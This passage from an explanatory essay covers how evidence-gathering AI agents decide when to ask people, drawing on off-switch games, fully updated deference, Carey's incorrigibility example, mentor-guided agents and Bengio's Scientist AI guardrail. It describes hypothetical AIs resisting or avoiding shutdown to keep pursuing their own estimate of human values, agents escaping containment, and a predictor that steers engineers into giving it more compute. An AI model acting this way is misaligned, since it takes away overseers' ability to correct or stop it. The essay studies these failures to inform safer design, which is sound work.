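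The assistant in this game can only ask "shall I run it?" If it could also say which code it had, the user would approve only the two good combinations, for an average payoff of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can leave every decision to the user if it can pass on everything it has observed. But in some of their games, giving the user more information or allowing limited communication makes the best assistant ask less often. A request to open the worker's file should therefore include what the system already knows, what it hopes to find, and how that could change its advice.

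### Building an assistant that learns the goal

Developers train most chatbots differently, partly on people's ratings of single replies. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue in *AssistanceZero* that this discourages clarifying questions and hedging. They instead trained an assistant with an assistance game, in which it helps a person build a house in the video game Minecraft. Only the person can see the plan, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans.

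An assistant trained with an ordinary reinforcement learning method did almost nothing, because early in training it mostly learned that placing or breaking a block was usually a mistake. Laidlaw and colleagues then built an assistant in which one part predicted the person's next moves and the rewards, and another searched for good actions given those predictions. With a simulated builder, this assistant raised the completed share of the house from about 71% to 80% and reduced the builder's actions from 200 to 158. In a study with real players, it significantly reduced the number of actions they needed, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant. It also learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

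A system that is uncertain about what people want has a reason to investigate them, and it will ask them only if asking is the best way to find out. The Minecraft assistant can't ask anything in words, so it learns the player's plan by watching. This is harmless when someone is building a house in a game, but a system that has to find out whether a worker minds it opening his file could read his private messages instead of asking him.

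### When the system has nothing left to ask

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that their result may not hold if the robot has other sources of information. It might then disable its off switch, learn what it needs elsewhere, and decide for itself. Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has developed this into an objection called fully updated deference. A system that lets people decide because they know something it doesn't will have no reason to do so once it has learned everything it can from them.

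Scott Alexander's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) illustrates the objection with an AI that thinks people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. All three theories are wrong. When it starts making blue paperclips, people rush to switch it off, so it rules those out. Suppose the right choice between the other two is worth 100 to it and the wrong one nothing, so a guess is worth 50. If it expects people to achieve 60 after switching it off, letting them do so is better than guessing. But if it resists, finds out which of the two theories fits people better, and then acts on that, it can get nearly 100. Because it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist while it is still uncertain.

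The blog prints a written exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of the off-switch game, about the objection. Russell answers that the AI in the story is certain of something false, which could happen only if its designers had given the truth a probability of zero. He adds that an AI only slightly wrong about what people want would probably still serve them much better than they could serve themselves. He also argues that continuing to observe is an action, so an AI unsure what people want has a reason to ask permission for that too, unless observing is guaranteed to be harmless.

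Yudkowsky replies that the AI doesn't have to be certain before it stops asking. It stops once it expects the drawbacks of gathering more evidence to outweigh the benefits. He thinks that under any rule we can currently state for learning human values, the AI would still be far from those values when it stopped. Even a perfect rule would produce an AI that doesn't need correcting, which is different from one that accepts correction.

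Alexander thinks the disagreement is about whether an AI could end up with a mistaken view of human values that nobody can correct. Russell's point about observation depends on this too, because an AI asks before observing only if it thinks people might object. For example, an AI that only considered theories in which humans value office supplies would see nothing wrong with watching everyone.

### How a small error removes the reason to ask

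*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that one programming mistake can remove a system's incentive to follow shutdown commands. In one example, a safe action gains a person 1. A risky action is equally likely to gain them 2 or lose them 50, and only the person knows which. There is also a 10% chance that the programmers made a sign error that makes the system count the loss of 50 as a gain of 54.

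A system with this error takes the risky action whatever the person says, because it rates both possible outcomes above the safe action. The person's instruction has no value to it, just as the gauge had none to the overconfident purchasing system. The error does damage in 5% of cases, and people lose 2.5 on average, more than they could ever earn in the game. An off switch doesn't help if the system decides whether to obey it, because the faulty system calculates that obeying would mean giving up 54.

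Forcing the system to stop when told helps. The person can ask for the safe action and switch the system off if it disobeys, which earns 0.9 on average. But the faulty version will avoid the place where the switch works if it can. Carey also considers rewarding the system for being switched off. If the reward is large, even a system without the error prefers being switched off to doing its job. If the reward matches what the system would have earned by continuing, a tiny advantage or disadvantage to avoiding the switch determines whether the system avoids it.

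Carey concludes that theorems about uncertainty are "no substitute for a working shutdown button". He prefers a safeguard that relies on one small, carefully checked module, because a designer is more likely to get that right than a description of everything people might want.

A developer can test for this kind of error by answering the system's question "yes" in one run and "no" in another. If the system opens the file in both runs, the answer had no effect on what it did.

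It is reasonable to think that fully updated deference, as Yudkowsky describes it, may not matter for a long time, because today's systems are nowhere near having learned everything they could about people. But a system doesn't need to be very capable to become too sure about one file. In a comment, a co-author of *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* describes an AI that is convinced you love vanilla ice cream. When you ask for chocolate, it decides that you are biased against admitting your plain tastes.

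### Leaving the exploration to a mentor

A system that knows what people want can still harm them by taking actions whose effects it doesn't know. An agent that explores everything eventually destroys itself or loses the ability to explore. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes an agent that leaves its exploring to a human mentor.

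The agent works in episodes. In an ordinary episode, it chooses the actions it expects to earn the most reward before the episode ends. In an exploratory episode, the mentor chooses all of the actions and the agent learns from what happens. At the start of each episode, the agent estimates how much it would learn about the world and about the mentor's way of acting if the mentor took over. It measures this by how far its probabilities would shift, as the knowledge-seeking agent does. It then hands over with probability:

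min(1, *η* × expected information gain)

The designers choose *η*. If *η* is 0.5 and the agent expects to gain 1.2 units of information, the mentor takes over with 60% probability. If the agent expects to gain 0.02 units, the probability is 1%.

Cohen and colleagues' agent uses curiosity only as a signal that it should get help from its mentor. They prove that it needs the mentor less and less, because it starts with a finite amount of uncertainty and so has only a finite amount to learn. They also prove that it eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

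The physical setup provides a second safeguard. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with an operator, and the episode ends when the operator leaves. The agent can't affect anything outside until then, and by that time it has received all the episode's reward. Influencing the outside world therefore can't increase the reward it is trying to maximize. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent unambitious. They prove that, under a further assumption they could test only empirically, it eventually learns that outside interference is useless.

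These guarantees rest on strong assumptions. The agent must have the true descriptions of the world and of its mentor among those it considers. That would require simulating the entire world alongside many alternatives, so nobody can run such an agent. The guarantees also hold only eventually, so the agent may be wrong early on. The agent uses its own beliefs to estimate how much it would learn from its mentor, so an overconfident practical version could ask too rarely. Finally, the room has to stay sealed, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face got out of environments meant to contain them.

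The mentor can also make mistakes. If the mentor is a doctor who opens files without permission, the agent may learn to do the same.

Cohen and Hutter have also proposed a pessimistic agent, which judges a plan by the worst result it considers plausible and defers to a mentor if that result looks bad. Suppose a repair system thinks a new solvent has a 98% chance of saving 10 and a 2% chance of ruining a machine worth 100. The solvent's average value is 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 7.8, so an ordinary agent would try it. A pessimistic agent that counts a 2% chance as plausible would judge the solvent by the loss of 100 and ask the mentor. If it ignored chances below 5%, it would try the solvent.

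A developer therefore has to decide how unlikely a danger must be before the system may ignore it. The system will ask about nearly everything if this limit is too strict and act despite real dangers if it is too loose. No limit protects against a danger the system hasn't identified, unless the system also asks when a situation is unfamiliar.

### Understanding without acting

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose removing the motive to investigate. Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world but pursue no goals in it. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. They suggest using the system to help scientists, to research safer AI, and as a guardrail for AI agents. As a guardrail, it would estimate how likely an agent's proposed action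 was to cause harm and block the action if the risk was too high.

In a later talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio compares such a system to the laws of physics, which predict what happens but don't prefer any outcome. He also describes how developers would handle unreliable training data by converting each text into statements that are certainly true. A proven theorem would become "X is true", while a tweet or a claim in a scientific paper would become "someone wrote X". From the papers that mention vegetative electron microscopy, the system would learn only that somebody had written about it. It could then weigh explanations of why they did, including that the technique exists.

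This design addresses the defect in training data more directly than the others do, but someone still has to sort the statements. An audience member pointed out that attackers could try to exploit the sorting. Bengio answered that developers would label a statement as true only if they knew it was, and would have to protect the process that records where each text came from.

Bengio's Scientist AI would not gather its own evidence during training, so people or other machines would have to supply new measurements. Bengio rules out two-way contact with the world because a predictor rewarded for accuracy after its release could make biased predictions that influence people, for example by getting engineers to give it more computing power. It could also make the world easier to predict. Silver and Sutton propose nearly the opposite, that systems should learn mainly from acting.

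Bengio also argues that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. He draws a comparison with the board game Go. If only one move in 100 is good and a player needs about 100 good moves in a row, random play wins with a probability of about 10⁻²⁰⁰. A predictor that could reliably steer the world towards a goal despite opposition would have to be just as exact, so such predictors make up a tiny share of all possible ones. This argument covers only accidents, because training that rewarded steering the world would not pick predictors at random. He therefore also needs the ban on two-way contact.

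The system would sort statements into true, false and unknown. With enough data and computing power, people could trust its confident answers, though Bengio doesn't claim that it would reveal everything it knows. If it couldn't tell whether an action was harmful, the guardrail would block it, so too little knowledge would show up as many blocked actions. A more dangerous failure, and one harder to notice, would occur if words such as "harm" came to mean something different inside the system. Bengio considers this one of the harder parts of the plan and suggests testing whether the system still uses words as ordinary language models do.

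#### Who chooses the experiments

Bengio calls his system a theoretical scientist that plans no experiments, though he says people could later use it to plan them. Bengio and colleagues argue that probabilities are enough to do this planning. People could list possible experiments and ask how likely each result would be under each theory. They could then calculate which experiment would best distinguish the theories, without needing an agent whose goal is to find the answer.

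Suppose two theories about how polarising posts affect people are equally likely. An experiment on users would settle the question, providing one bit of information, but it has a 5% chance of seriously harming someone. A study of existing records would harm nobody, but it would point to the right theory only 90% of the time, so it would provide about 0.53 bits. A system that ranked the options by information alone would put the experiment first.

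The person choosing would have to ask about harm separately and decide whether the extra information justified the harm. Bengio says people should set limits on such harm, ideally through democratic decisions. If developers connected the ranking directly to laboratory equipment to save time, the combined system would be an agent again and would run whichever experiments taught it most.

### Rules about what a system may investigate

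Developers also write down how they want their models to behave, as Anthropic does in its constitution and OpenAI does in its Model Spec. For a system that gathers evidence, written rules have an advantage over a design based on uncertainty, because they can still apply when the system is sure. A rule such as "Ask before you open a medical file" applies whether the system is 60% or 99% confident.

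Instructions help only if the system follows them. In the test by Kalai and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 guessed a birthday despite its instructions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face often knew they were exceeding their task. Neither case measures how often models in general break rules.

A developer can make a rule part of the reward, as with the deduction for opening the file without permission, but a valuable enough file would outweigh any fixed deduction. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves more generally that no single reward that an agent adds up and maximises meets all the standard conditions for accepting correction across all situations in which the agent can switch itself off, tamper with its reward or cause a catastrophe. The paper proposes separate objectives in a strict order, so that the agent considers its task only after it has satisfied the safety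 objectives. Such an agent would not open a file if a higher objective ruled that out, however valuable the file was.

Under a strict ranking, if the top objective is to make intrusion as unlikely as possible, even a one-in-a-million difference in that risk outweighs everything the worker needs. To avoid this, designers have to decide how much risk is acceptable, which brings back the judgement the ranking was supposed to replace.

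Training can also reward deference itself. *The Veto Variable* describes the AI researcher Paul Christiano's argument that rewarding systems for deferring, and penalising them for avoiding shutdown, could plausibly keep them willing to accept correction. If that works, a system might defer even when confident. But a developer can't assume that deference learned in a training exercise will carry over to a new kind of investigation.

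Software outside the model is a safer way to enforce the most serious limits. If the hospital's computer keeps a file locked until the worker approves, a model that is overconfident or misreads its instructions still can't open it. Carey recommends this kind of small module. It works only if the model has no way around it, such as another employee's password.

### A checklist for a deployed agent

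Before releasing an agent that can gather evidence, a developer should settle four things. For the system that advises the worker, the answers might look like this:

| Decision | Rule for the advice system | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Which sources it may consult | Current regulations, medical guidance and anything the worker gives it | It uses a source that nobody listed, or obeys instructions it found on a web page |
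| What needs permission | Opening his file, contacting his doctor or employer, running tests on him | It asks after it has already looked, or looks elsewhere after he refuses |
| What must be reversible | Any change it makes without asking, such as edits to its own draft | It publishes, deletes or overwrites something that nobody can restore |
| When to stop looking | When no likely finding would change its advice, or when it has used up its allowance of searches | It keeps searching although its advice stays the same |

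The system needs permission to read private information even if it changes nothing, because the worker can't make the system's operators forget what it has shown them. Permission should cover only one purpose. If the worker lets the system read his file to check for kidney disease, he hasn't agreed to let it search the file for clues about his employer.

The limit on searches has to come from outside the system's own calculation, which may keep justifying one more source that is easy to check. But a fixed limit can cut off a search the worker needs, so the system should be able to ask for a higher limit and explain what it is still looking for.

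A system that reaches its limit without an answer should report what it checked and what it still doesn't know. Developers have to reward such reports in training. Otherwise, the system has a reason to guess or to look where it isn't allowed.
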